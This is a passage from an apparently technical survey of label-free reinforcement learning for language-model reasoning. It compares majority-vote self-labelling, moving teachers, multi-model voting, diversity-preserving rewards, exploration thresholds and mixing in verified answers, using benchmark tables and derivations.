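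Zhang and colleagues also trained with a frozen teacher to test whether the teacher needs updating. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

| Model and training set | Majority voting | Frozen teacher | Moving teacher | Ground-truth training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
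| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The moving teacher did better than the frozen one in every row. With Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% correct. The moving teacher's labels became steadily more accurate, while those from ordinary majority voting improved briefly and then became almost entirely wrong. These results contradict Shafayat and colleagues' suggestion that updating the labels brings little benefit. Their starting model was already specialized in mathematics, so its first votes may have left less room for improvement.

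As with the rephrased questions, GSM8K makes label-free training look closer to training with known answers than the other three benchmarks do. On those three, Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO-14k averaged 46.6% with majority voting, 50.4% with the moving teacher and 57.6% with true answers. The teacher closed about a third of the gap between majority voting and true answers.

Stability in mathematics did not always carry over to other subjects. After training on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 44.8% before training and 43.4% after ordinary majority voting.

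The lag also lowers accuracy on small training sets, where collapse is unlikely anyway. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the AMC test questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 41.6% with the moving teacher and 44.4% with majority voting, and Qwen3-8B-Base reached 49.3% and 51.4%. However, the models trained with the teacher kept more varied answers, and both had a higher pass@64.

### Combining the votes of the policy and its copy

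*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps a moving average of the policy, called the momentum model, with a suggested coefficient such as 0.99. For each question, the policy generates 24 rollouts and the momentum model generates eight, and the majority answer among all 32 becomes the label. Only the policy's rollouts earn rewards and enter the update.

The policy therefore supplies three quarters of the votes. If more than two thirds of its rollouts agree on an answer, that answer wins even when all the momentum rollouts agree on a different one. For example, suppose all eight momentum rollouts are correct. If 17 of the policy's 24 rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other seven are correct, the wrong answer wins 17 to 15. If only 15 give the wrong answer and the other nine are correct, the correct answer wins 17 to 15. In this respect, M-GRPO is closer to ordinary majority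 voting than Co-rewarding-II is.

Bai and colleagues add a filter against premature confidence. For each question, they compute the entropy of every rollout and find the first and third quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. They drop a rollout from both the vote and the update if its entropy is below

$$Q_1 - 0.75\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

With quartiles of 0.30 and 0.50, for instance, the threshold is 0.15. The threshold is relative, so it falls as the whole group becomes more confident. The filter removes unusually confident rollouts but cannot stop a general loss of entropy.

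The next table compares M-GRPO with plain majority voting for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on MATH without its answers. The values are percentages. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 29.9 |
| Majority voting, best checkpoint | 79.2 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 35.0 |
| Majority voting, final checkpoint | 47.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 25.9 |
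| M-GRPO, final checkpoint | 79.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 37.7 |
| M-GRPO with the filter, final checkpoint | 79.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 35.5 |

(Bai and colleagues label the fourth row as a second majority-voting result, but the gain on a coding benchmark that they claim for M-GRPO matches its scores.)

The momentum model prevented a loss of about 32 points on MATH-500 within the run, but it barely improved on the best checkpoint of ordinary training. Anyone with enough labelled questions to find that checkpoint could get most of the same accuracy by stopping early. The filter added little, with gains of less than one problem on each of the two AIME exams and a lower GPQA score.

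Bai and colleagues also tested whether more rollouts would stabilize ordinary majority voting, and found that they slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Peak accuracy did not rise steadily either. At a temperature of 1.1, the best MATH-500 scores were 75.2%, 74.1%, 79.2% and 76.2% with 16, 32, 64 and 128 rollouts. The harder questions in DAPO, which He and colleagues used, may explain why they got the opposite result.

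### What a slow copy can and cannot delay

If the teacher starts as a copy of the policy and the policy's most common answer to a question is wrong, the teacher's vote produces a wrong label from the first step, and the policy learns that answer. Once every policy rollout matches the teacher's answer, all advantages are zero. The teacher keeps moving towards a policy that already gives the same answer, so only updates on other questions can change either model's answer.

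Like the work of He and colleagues, *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that, with idealized updates, a policy trained on its own majority vote converges to a single answer, right or wrong. If a slower copy of the policy provides the labels instead, they lag behind the current policy but add no information about which answers are correct.

A slow teacher is more useful against a drift towards the same answer on every question. If the policy starts to answer 0 everywhere while the teacher's answers still vary, the zeros get no reward on most questions, and training makes them less frequent. The drift can continue only if the teacher also starts to answer 0 on most questions.

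A small extension of Ding's theory shows how much protection this gives. Take two possible answers, with half the questions favouring each. Let $w$ be a small shift of all the policy's answers in one direction and $v$ the same shift in the teacher's. To a first approximation,

$$\dot w = -a\,w + b\,v, \qquad \dot v = \varepsilon\,(w - v).$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly the existing labels pull the policy back, $b$ how strongly shifted labels push it further, and $\varepsilon$ how fast the teacher follows. With a frozen teacher, $\varepsilon$ and $v$ are zero and the shift dies away. Without a separate teacher, $v = w$ and the shift grows if $b > a$. With a moving teacher, the determinant of the system is $\varepsilon(a-b)$, so the shift still grows if $b > a$, however small $\varepsilon$ is, and a slower teacher only slows the growth.

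Delay can still prevent collapse. If the teacher slows the shift enough, the model may settle on separate answers before it collapses, and in Ding's theory the shift then fades. Those answers may still be wrong. This argument treats $a$ and $b$ as constant over short periods, and nobody has tested it on a language model.

The published runs are too short to show whether a slower teacher prevents collapse or only delays it. Zhang and colleagues trained for at most 330 steps. If the same schedule were stretched over 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the final teacher would come from the model as it was before training and about 61% from the second half of training, so the teacher would be much closer to the current policy. A fair test would extend the runs well beyond the point where training with ordinary voting collapses and keep measuring label accuracy.

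### A vote among four model families

Models from different developers may have different favourites to begin with, which a copy cannot offer. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, train four such models together on shared labels. They call the method RLCCF, short for reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback. Each model answers a question 16 times. If $n_m(a)$ is the number of times model $m$ gives answer $a$, the label is

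$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{m=1}^{4} s_m\, n_m(a),$$

where $s_m$ is the model's self-consistency, the vote share of its own most common answer. Each model then trains with GRPO on its own 16 rollouts, using the common label.

The weights are based on a strong correlation between self-consistency and accuracy on MATH-500, ranging from 0.89 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.99 for GLM-4-9B. Training can break this relation, because it makes a model more consistent whether its answers are right or wrong. Suppose one model has collapsed and answers 0 to everything. Its self-consistency is 1, so its answer scores 16. If the other three models all favour the correct answer with a vote share of $s$, that answer scores $3 \times 16s^2$. It wins only if $s$ is above about 0.58, compared with about 0.33 in an unweighted vote. The weighting therefore makes a collapsed model harder to outvote on hard questions.

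Yuan and colleagues trained for three epochs on 700 MATH problems, 100 from each of seven subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. The last row is for a majority vote among all four models.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | RLCCF, unweighted | RLCCF, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
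| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 25.5 |
| Group vote | 48.7 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 50.9 |

RLCCF improves the individual models by only 0.2 to 1.5 points over TTRL. Without the weights, two of the four did slightly worse than with TTRL. The clearest benefit is in the group vote, which improved with RLCCF but declined slightly when each model trained alone. For a 64-response vote on each question, RLCCF needs 64 responses in total, while four separate TTRL runs need 256. However, RLCCF requires all four models to be available at once.

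This experiment provides little evidence about preventing collapse. The published scores show no collapse of TTRL within the three epochs, or only about 260 steps at eight questions per step. Of the methods Yuan and colleagues tested, only self-certainty collapsed repeatedly. They also report no comparison with ground-truth training.

### When errors coincide

Yuan and colleagues justify the shared vote with a model in which each answer is a point scattered around the truth, displaced by a bias specific to the language model. If the biases are independent with a mean of zero, their average approaches zero as the number of models grows. With only four models, some bias remains even then. If the biases have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of the average over $N$ models is

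$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

For four models, this is $0.25\sigma^2$ if their biases are independent but $0.85\sigma^2$ if the biases have a correlation of 0.8. Adding more models cannot bring it below $\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging only approximates voting, because the average of two wrong numerical answers is usually not an answer either model gave.

In a simpler example, answers are only right or wrong, and two models each have an error rate of 30%. The chance that both are wrong on a question is $0.3^2 + \rho \times 0.3 \times 0.7$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between their errors.

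| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 49% | 65.8% |
| Exactly one right | 42% | 8.4% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 25.8% |
| Share of one model's errors on which the other is right | 70% | 14% |
| Accuracy where they agree, if wrong answers always match | 84% | 72% |

The second model's labels are wrong 30% of the time in both columns. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model is right on 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, so it can expose those errors. If the errors are strongly correlated, it is right on only 14% of those questions, and training only on answers the models agree on raises label accuracy from 70% to just 72%.

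If two models err independently and give the same wrong answer in only a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, accuracy on agreed answers rises from 84% to about 96%. Models that learned from the same material may share particular misconceptions and so agree on wrong answers more often, which would reduce this gain. When two equally accurate models disagree, there is no way to determine from their votes alone which one is right.

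Yuan and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that their models are independent, because the models come from different developers and differ in architecture and training data, but they do not measure how correlated the models are. Their benchmark scores cannot establish independence either. Before training, the group vote was correct on 81.2% of MATH-500, compared with 49% to 65% for single responses, but a vote among many responses from one model would also beat that model's single responses. On AIME 2024, the group vote was correct on six of the 30 problems both before and after joint training.

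The case for using other models is stronger when their strengths clearly differ. Yuan and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 100 mathematics and 100 programming problems. Each model alone struggled outside its speciality, while the pair improved steadily across the mixed set. Both models belong to the same family, so the models need not come from different developers if they have learned different skills.

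A small labelled sample can show whether a proposed second model makes different errors from the first. On 200 questions, two models that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on about 18 if their errors were independent and about 52 if the correlation were 0.8, a gap large enough to see despite sampling noise. The count needs repeating during joint training, because shared labels reward the models for giving the same answers. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, separately trained models favoured different answers, while jointly trained ones converged on the correct one. If the shared label were wrong, the same process would remove the disagreement that could have exposed the error.

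## Keeping the model's answers diverse

Ordinary majority voting can also make a single model's answers all agree. Once the correct answer stops appearing in a question's rollouts, later votes cannot select it, a verifier cannot confirm it, and GRPO cannot reinforce it.

Pass@1 doesn't reveal a loss of diversity. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions correctly 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@16 is 99.7%, because 16 attempts almost always include a correct one. Suppose training then makes the model give the same answer every time it sees a given question, and it gets four of the ten right. Pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@16 also becomes 40%, down from 99.7%.

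*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly this outcome. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a pass@1 of 10.0% and a pass@16 of 32.4% on AIME 2024. After TTRL on the same 30 problems, both were 16.7%, because the model solved five problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25. The 8-billion-parameter version ended at 20.0% on both measures.

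### Tokens, reasoning and final answers

Diversity can refer to tokens, reasoning or final answers. Token entropy measures only token diversity. Reasoning is diverse if responses solve a problem by different methods, even when they reach the same answer. Only the diversity of final answers directly determines whether a correct one is still available.

Token entropy is a poor measure of answer diversity. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined produced almost random tokens followed by a stock answer, so its tokens varied widely even though its answers hardly did. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found in *Two is better than one* that two intrinsic rewards moved entropy in opposite directions. Training on self-certainty alone shrank the responses to templates of about 100 tokens with very low entropy. Training on agreement alone raised entropy and made responses longer.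 Both runs ended with an accuracy of zero on GSM8K.

### Rewarding unusual reasoning within the majority

Zhou and colleagues call their method EVOL-RL. It uses the majority vote to decide which responses to favour and a novelty score to rank responses that have the same status in the vote. For each question, the algorithm

1. takes a majority vote among the rollouts and divides them into those that agree with the winner and those that don't;
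2. converts the reasoning in each rollout into a vector with an embedding model and measures the cosine similarity between every pair;
3. computes the novelty of rollout $i$ as $u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_i + m_i)$, where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the rollouts on its own side of the vote and $m_i$ is its highest similarity to any other rollout;
4. rescales novelty on each side of the vote to a score $\tilde u_i$ between 0 and 1, and gives the reward

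$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the rollout agrees with the majority,} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if it has no valid answer.} \end{cases}$$

A majority rollout therefore always gets a higher reward than a minority one. Suppose that five of eight rollouts agree, with novelty scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the other three score 0, 0.5 and 1. The majority rollouts then get advantages from +0.42 to +1.08, and the minority rollouts from −1.58 to −0.92. The average advantages are +0.75 and −1.25, almost the same as the +0.77 and −1.29 under plain majority voting. When the vote is divided, rewarding novelty therefore hardly reduces how strongly training favours the majority answer.

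When all eight responses give the same answer, majority voting rewards them identically, so the model gets no update. EVOL-RL still ranks the responses by novelty, and GRPO's normalization scales the small differences in reward up to advantages between about −1.5 and +1.5. The model therefore keeps learning to vary its reasoning on questions where its answer is already settled, even if that answer is wrong.

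Two other components support diversity: one adds the average token entropy to the training objective, and the other raises the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, so a higher limit mainly helps rare tokens.

Early in EVOL-RL training, entropy and response length fell sharply, as they did under TTRL, but they later recovered along with accuracy on AIME 2025. The recovery may have come late because, under the reward formula, novelty gains influence only as votes become unanimous. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 on AIME 2025, which none of the models were trained on.

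| Model | Training questions | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 8.2 / 30.8 | 15.6 / 35.9 | 21.6 / 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 16.5 / 34.3 | 20.2 / 44.4 |
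| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 11.4 / 25.4 | 16.5 / 34.7 |

Across all five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 points in pass@16. Other label-free methods also reduced the variety of answers, as TTRL did. After training on MATH-500, Co-Reward, the label-swapping method of Zhang and colleagues, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 13.6% but lowered its pass@16 from 32.4% to 25.9%. EVOL-RL raised both scores, to 19.0% and 43.2% respectively.

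Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the model still produces correct answers when the majority is wrong. On MATH-500 questions whose majority answer was wrong, they counted how often at least one rollout was right. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. Some of the fall under TTRL may come from a change in which questions were counted, because questions drop out when their majority becomes correct and those that remain are probably harder. That makes the rise under EVOL-RL more impressive. A language model judge also found more variety among correct solutions. The share of pairs that used different approaches grew from 11.1% to 22.2%, though the judge compared only 25 pairs before training and 51 after.

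In the ablations, the component that mattered more depended on the training set. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, while removing the entropy term lowered it only to 38.5%. When the model trained on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward had little effect, but removing the entropy term left scores on all five benchmarks within two points of the untrained model's, except pass@16 on AIME 2025, which fell slightly further. In that run, the model seems to have learned almost nothing, rather than learning and then collapsing.

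The same three components also improved training with ground-truth answers, adding 8.5 points to pass@1 and 12.7 to pass@16 on AIME 2024. A fair comparison between label-free and ground-truth training should therefore use the same components in both runs. If only the label-free run has them, it can appear to close a gap that would reopen if the ground-truth run had them too.

### Branching and reweighting by entropy

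Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ETTRL*, use entropy to decide where rollouts should diverge. The algorithm generates a complete response, finds the $N$ tokens at which the model was least certain, and writes $B$ new continuations from each. With $M$ initial responses, the vote has $M(1+BN)$ rollouts. Liu and colleagues set $M=12$ and $N=B=2$, which gives 60. If the branching points are spread evenly along the response, each continuation reuses half of it on average, so the tree needs only

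$$\frac{1+0.5\,BN}{1+BN} = 60\%$$

of the tokens of independent sampling. The time saved is smaller, because graphics processors handle independent rollouts more efficiently.

Any error before a branching point also affects every continuation from it, so 60 branches give the vote less information than 60 independent rollouts would. For example, if two branches of the same tree had a correlation of 0.5 in whether they favour a given answer, the 60 branches would carry about as much information as 20 independent votes.

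The other part of ETTRL changes the advantages in one of two ways. One is to limit them to the range from −2 to +2. For a two-valued reward, this affects votes in which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the rollouts agree. It weakens the push towards a barely supported label and the push against a few dissenting rollouts. If 31 of 32 rollouts agree, the remaining one gets an advantage of −2 instead of −5.57.

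The other version multiplies each advantage by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The factor is lower for responses with above-average entropy, so uncertain responses get smaller updates and confident ones get larger updates. For rewarded responses, this strengthens confidence instead of protecting variety, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to sustain exploration.

They report only pass@1, here averaged over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500:

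| Model | TTRL | Branching | Limited advantages | Entropy-weighted advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |

These gains of 0.6 to 3.7 points don't show whether correct alternatives survived. The largest relative gain, 69% for Llama on AIME 2024, is a rise from 10.0% to 16.9%, or about two problems. On MATH-500, branching lowered Llama's score from 63.7% to 59.5%.

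More entropy isn't always better. Liu and colleagues found that training with branching collapsed when the sampling temperature was too high. *SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) trains only on selected tokens and regularizes entropy using a band with lower and upper limits. The band can therefore counter both premature certainty and near-random text, whereas a plain entropy bonus only raises entropy.

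### Restraining the tokens that lose entropy

Joarder and colleagues combine two intrinsic rewards and restrict the tokens that would reduce entropy most. The first reward is the share of a question's rollouts that give the same answer, so minority answers also earn something. The second is self-certainty, which would dominate a simple sum because the two rewards have very different scales. The algorithm therefore normalizes each reward within the group before averaging them.

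The restriction is called KL-Cov. For each token $y_i$ in a batch, the algorithm computes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i) = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\big)\,\big(A_i - \bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. The value is high for a probable token in a response with a high advantage, and for an improbable token in one with a low advantage. Making the first more probable and the second less so concentrates the distribution. The algorithm selects the 2% of tokens with the highest values and adds a penalty of $0.05\,|\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)|$ to their loss, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. All other tokens train as usual.

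Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH for 340 steps, or nearly six passes through the data. The runs using the two rewards without KL-Cov degenerated around step 240. With KL-Cov, the model retained about 88.9% of its peak GSM8K pass@1 at the last step, close to the share retained with ground-truth training.

KL-Cov had therefore lost some accuracy by the end of the experiment, and may still have been losing it. Its penalty is likely to delay collapse rather than prevent it, because it compares each new policy with the one from the same step. This slows every change but never pulls the model back towards answers it has already abandoned. A separate KL penalty does pull the model back towards its starting point, but its coefficient is 0.005, and He and colleagues found that this value postponed collapse by only about 40 steps. Pass@1 also doesn't measure whether KL-Cov kept correct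 answers available on questions where the majority answer was wrong.

### A lower and an upper boundary for exploration

All these methods need a coefficient, which their designers chose by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large it must be. They use "exploration" to mean anything added to the reward or the loss to stop the policy from concentrating on a few answers.

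Their model covers one question with $n$ possible answers, and it treats training as a continuous process. The reward for answer $i$ is the probability $p_i$ that another rollout agrees with it. The exploration term pulls all answers towards the equal probability $1/n$ with a strength $c$. Each answer has a logit $z_i$, the score from which the model computes its probability, and this changes at the rate

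$$\dot z_i = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac1n - p_i\Big).$$

Suppose that one answer leads with a probability of $M$ and that the others have $y = (1-M)/(n-1)$ each. Subtracting a trailing answer's equation from the leader's gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{M}{y} = (M-y)\left(\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M) - c\right).$$

The lead grows if $c$ is smaller than $\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$ and shrinks if $c$ is larger. With ten answers, this threshold is 0.10 when all answers are equally likely. It rises to a maximum of 0.28 when the leading answer has half the probability, then falls towards zero as that answer's probability approaches 1. For $n$ answers, the starting value is $1/n$ and the maximum is $n/(4(n-1))$. These two values divide the possible values of $c$ into three ranges. The table shows where the leading answer's probability ends up for one value of $c$ in each range.

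| Exploration strength $c$ | Leader starts at 0.15 | Leader starts at 0.30 | Leader starts at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the safeguard's strength $c$ is below 0.10, even a tiny lead grows until one answer dominates. Above 0.28, every lead disappears and the model chooses at random among the ten answers. Between these values, the outcome depends on the leading answer's initial probability. At $c=0.20$, a leading answer that starts below about 0.24 loses its lead, while one that starts higher grows to 0.76. Collapse can therefore be prevented with a lower strength early on, since a strength of 0.18 is enough when the leading answer has a probability of 0.20, but the full 0.28 is needed once it reaches 0.50.

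An experiment on a language model supported the upper boundary. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, using groups of 16. Measuring agreement within a finite group multiplies both boundaries by 14/16, to 0.0875 and 0.243. When they slowly increased the exploration strength, a collapsed model's answers became varied again at or just below 0.243 in all four seeds. But the answers to most questions had collapsed onto the same letter, so each run tested the theory on little more than one distribution.

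The boundaries depend on the reward and the algorithm, so a coefficient tuned for one setup may fail in another. For TTRL's majority reward with ten answers and 16 rollouts, they are 0.36 and 0.77. They rise to 0.81 and 1.59 if GRPO divides the reward, but not the exploration term, by the reward's standard deviation, as happens when the exploration term is a KL penalty or an entropy term in the loss. Hwang and Hwang make a rough comparison and find that the original TTRL's KL coefficient, 0.001, is far below the lower boundary for the majority reward.

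### Why temperature changes only the speed

Raising the sampling temperature makes rollouts more varied, but according to the same theory it does not prevent collapse. At temperature $\tau$, the model samples from $\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$. If training uses the same temperature to compute probabilities, the scaled logits $\tilde z = z/\tau$ follow the same path as at temperature 1, but $\tau^2$ times more slowly. At a temperature of 1.2, the sampled distribution therefore takes 1.44 times as long to reach the same collapsed state.

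Training at a higher sampling temperature can even make the model's answers less diverse when it is later used at temperature 1. To make the sampled distribution equally sharp at a higher temperature, training must drive the unscaled logits further apart, so the distribution at temperature 1 is sharper than the one sampled during training. In simulations, the distribution at temperature 1 collapsed after 950 steps when training used $\tau=1$, after 300 with $\tau=1.2$ and after 100 with $\tau=2$. Of 64 simulated runs with different temperatures, optimizers, starting policies and rewards, 62 collapsed onto the same answer.

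### A bonus for rare answers

DARE, by Du, Huang and Li (2026), rewards rare answers directly, with a bonus added before GRPO normalizes the reward. Hwang and Hwang show that this placement matters. In the version they analyse, an answer that occurs $N_a$ times in a group of $G$ rollouts earns a bonus of $-c_b\ln(N_a/G)$.

Take a nearly collapsed model that gives its leading answer in $G-1$ of the rollouts and another answer once. A majority rollout earns $1 + c_b\log\frac{G}{G-1}$ and the single other rollout $c_b\log G$. The rare answer earns more if

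$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}.$$

With 16 rollouts, the threshold is $1/\log 15$, or about 0.37. The group in this situation has only two different rewards, and GRPO's normalization gives the same advantages whether they differ by a little or a lot. A bonus just below the threshold therefore has no effect on the update, while one just above it reverses the update.

Adding the bonus after normalization raises the threshold it must exceed, because GRPO first magnifies the majority reward. Near collapse with 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of that reward is about 0.24. Dividing by it increases the difference between the rewards for majority and minority answers from 1 to about 4.1, so the bonus has to offset a larger difference.

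| Bonus with 16 rollouts | Coefficient needed |
|---|---|
| Before the normalization | 0.37 |
| After it, to keep a varied model from collapsing | 0.94 to 1.07 |
| After it, to restore a collapsed model | 1.53 |

While the model's answers are still varied, the coefficient after the normalization is twice as large for free-form answers and three times as large for questions with ten options.

The bonus rewards rare answers whether or not they are correct, so it helps a correct answer mainly after it has become rare. In the earlier vote, the wrong answer A got six of 16 rollouts, the correct answer B five, C three, and D and E one each. With a bonus coefficient of 0.45 before normalization, A gets an advantage of +1.09, D and E get +0.61, C gets −0.61 and B gets −1.18. B does worse than under plain majority voting, where it gets −0.77, because it is too common to get much of a bonus but still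 loses the vote.

#### The test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems with free-form answers. They used the true answers to choose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. With the eight rollouts per problem used at each step, the theory predicts a threshold of 0.51 before the normalization and 1.38 after it. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of its answered samples agreed.

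After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that could be assessed had collapsed, depending on the seed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the normalization reduced this to at most 1.9% in all six seeds. Adding the same bonus after the normalization had little effect, and 62% to 77% still collapsed. In further runs, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the normalization and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it. Both predictions fell within these ranges. In two runs with stronger bonuses, the model stopped using the required answer format.

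Preventing collapse had a price. The last column below gives the accuracy when a separately trained reward model chose one of 32 responses.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority voting | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority voting with a bonus of 0.6 | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers available on many more problems but eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1. Someone able to draw 32 samples and run the reward model would have done best with the untrained model. Majority voting reached 48.1%, close to the 50% that sharpening alone would produce, since the initial majority was right on half of the problems.

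EVOL-RL, in contrast, usually raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Two differences may explain this. Majority voting did not raise the accuracy of the majority answer on Hwang and Hwang's subset, whereas TTRL improved results on most of the benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' study. EVOL-RL also never rewards a minority answer more than the majority one, so it preserves more of the sharpening.

### Why the leading answer stays ahead

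Exploration that treats all answers alike cannot turn a wrong majority into a correct one. Hwang and Hwang prove this with a symmetry argument. Suppose two answers became equally probable at some point in training. The training equations treat the two identically, so they would stay equal from then on. The same reasoning applies backwards in time, so they must also have been equal from the start. An answer that starts ahead of another can therefore never fall behind it, because the two would first have to become equal.

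Smoothing towards equal probabilities, an entropy bonus on the answers and the bonus for rare answers affect how strongly the model favours its most probable answer, but at any strength they do not change which answer that is. In the running example, where the wrong answer has probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, these methods can keep the correct answer's probability substantial but cannot make it the most probable.

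The proof describes the average update on a single question. In real training, random sampling and updates on other questions can reorder answers that are nearly tied. In the single-letter test, the model's answer to some collapsed questions did switch to a different letter. The proof also doesn't cover the novelty score in EVOL-RL, which depends on the reasoning as well as on how often each answer occurs. But unusual reasoning isn't necessarily correct, and none of these mechanisms makes a reordering more likely to favour the correct answer. That requires a signal that depends on whether an answer is correct, such as a known solution or a verifier's check.

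## Anchoring training with a small set of verified answers

A known answer is the most direct signal of this kind. Checking the answers to a whole training set may take too much work, but most projects can check a few hundred. They can use those answers only to monitor a run, or also to train the model.

The simplest way to use verified answers is to train on a mix of labelled and unlabelled questions. Answers to labelled questions receive true rewards, and answers to the rest receive pseudo-rewards. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TRAPO* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled mathematics problems. The table also shows the paper's own method, TraPO, which trains only on selected votes. Scores are averages in percent over six mathematics benchmarks and over three tests of science and general knowledge.

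| Training | Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Majority voting | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| True answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Plain mixing, majority voting | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Plain mixing, self-certainty | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
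| True answers only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| True answers only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5 | 57.3 |

In mathematics, training on 1,000 true answers worked better than training on majority-vote answers to 45,000 questions, and adding 3,000 majority-vote answers to the true ones brought no improvement. Two later studies also found little benefit from combining true answers with votes. In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added labels for a tenth of the questions to majority voting, and the score rose only from 42.7% to 43.2%. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled a random 20% of each batch for four models, and the scores changed by between −1.1 and +0.1 points.

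### Why true rewards leave wrong votes in place

GRPO computes advantages separately for each question, so a true reward on one question does not affect the advantages on another. If the majority answer to an unlabelled question is wrong, the update reinforces it as strongly as it would without any labelled questions. Suppose a batch has 16 labelled and 48 unlabelled questions, and the majority answer is wrong on 40% of the unlabelled ones. Then about 19 questions train the model towards wrong answers, more than the 16 with verified answers.

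Labels can still help indirectly, since a skill learned on labelled questions may make the correct answer to an unlabelled question more common than a wrong one that had been winning the majority vote. But the labelled questions influence training less as the model learns to answer them, while wrong answers that still win the vote continue to be rewarded.

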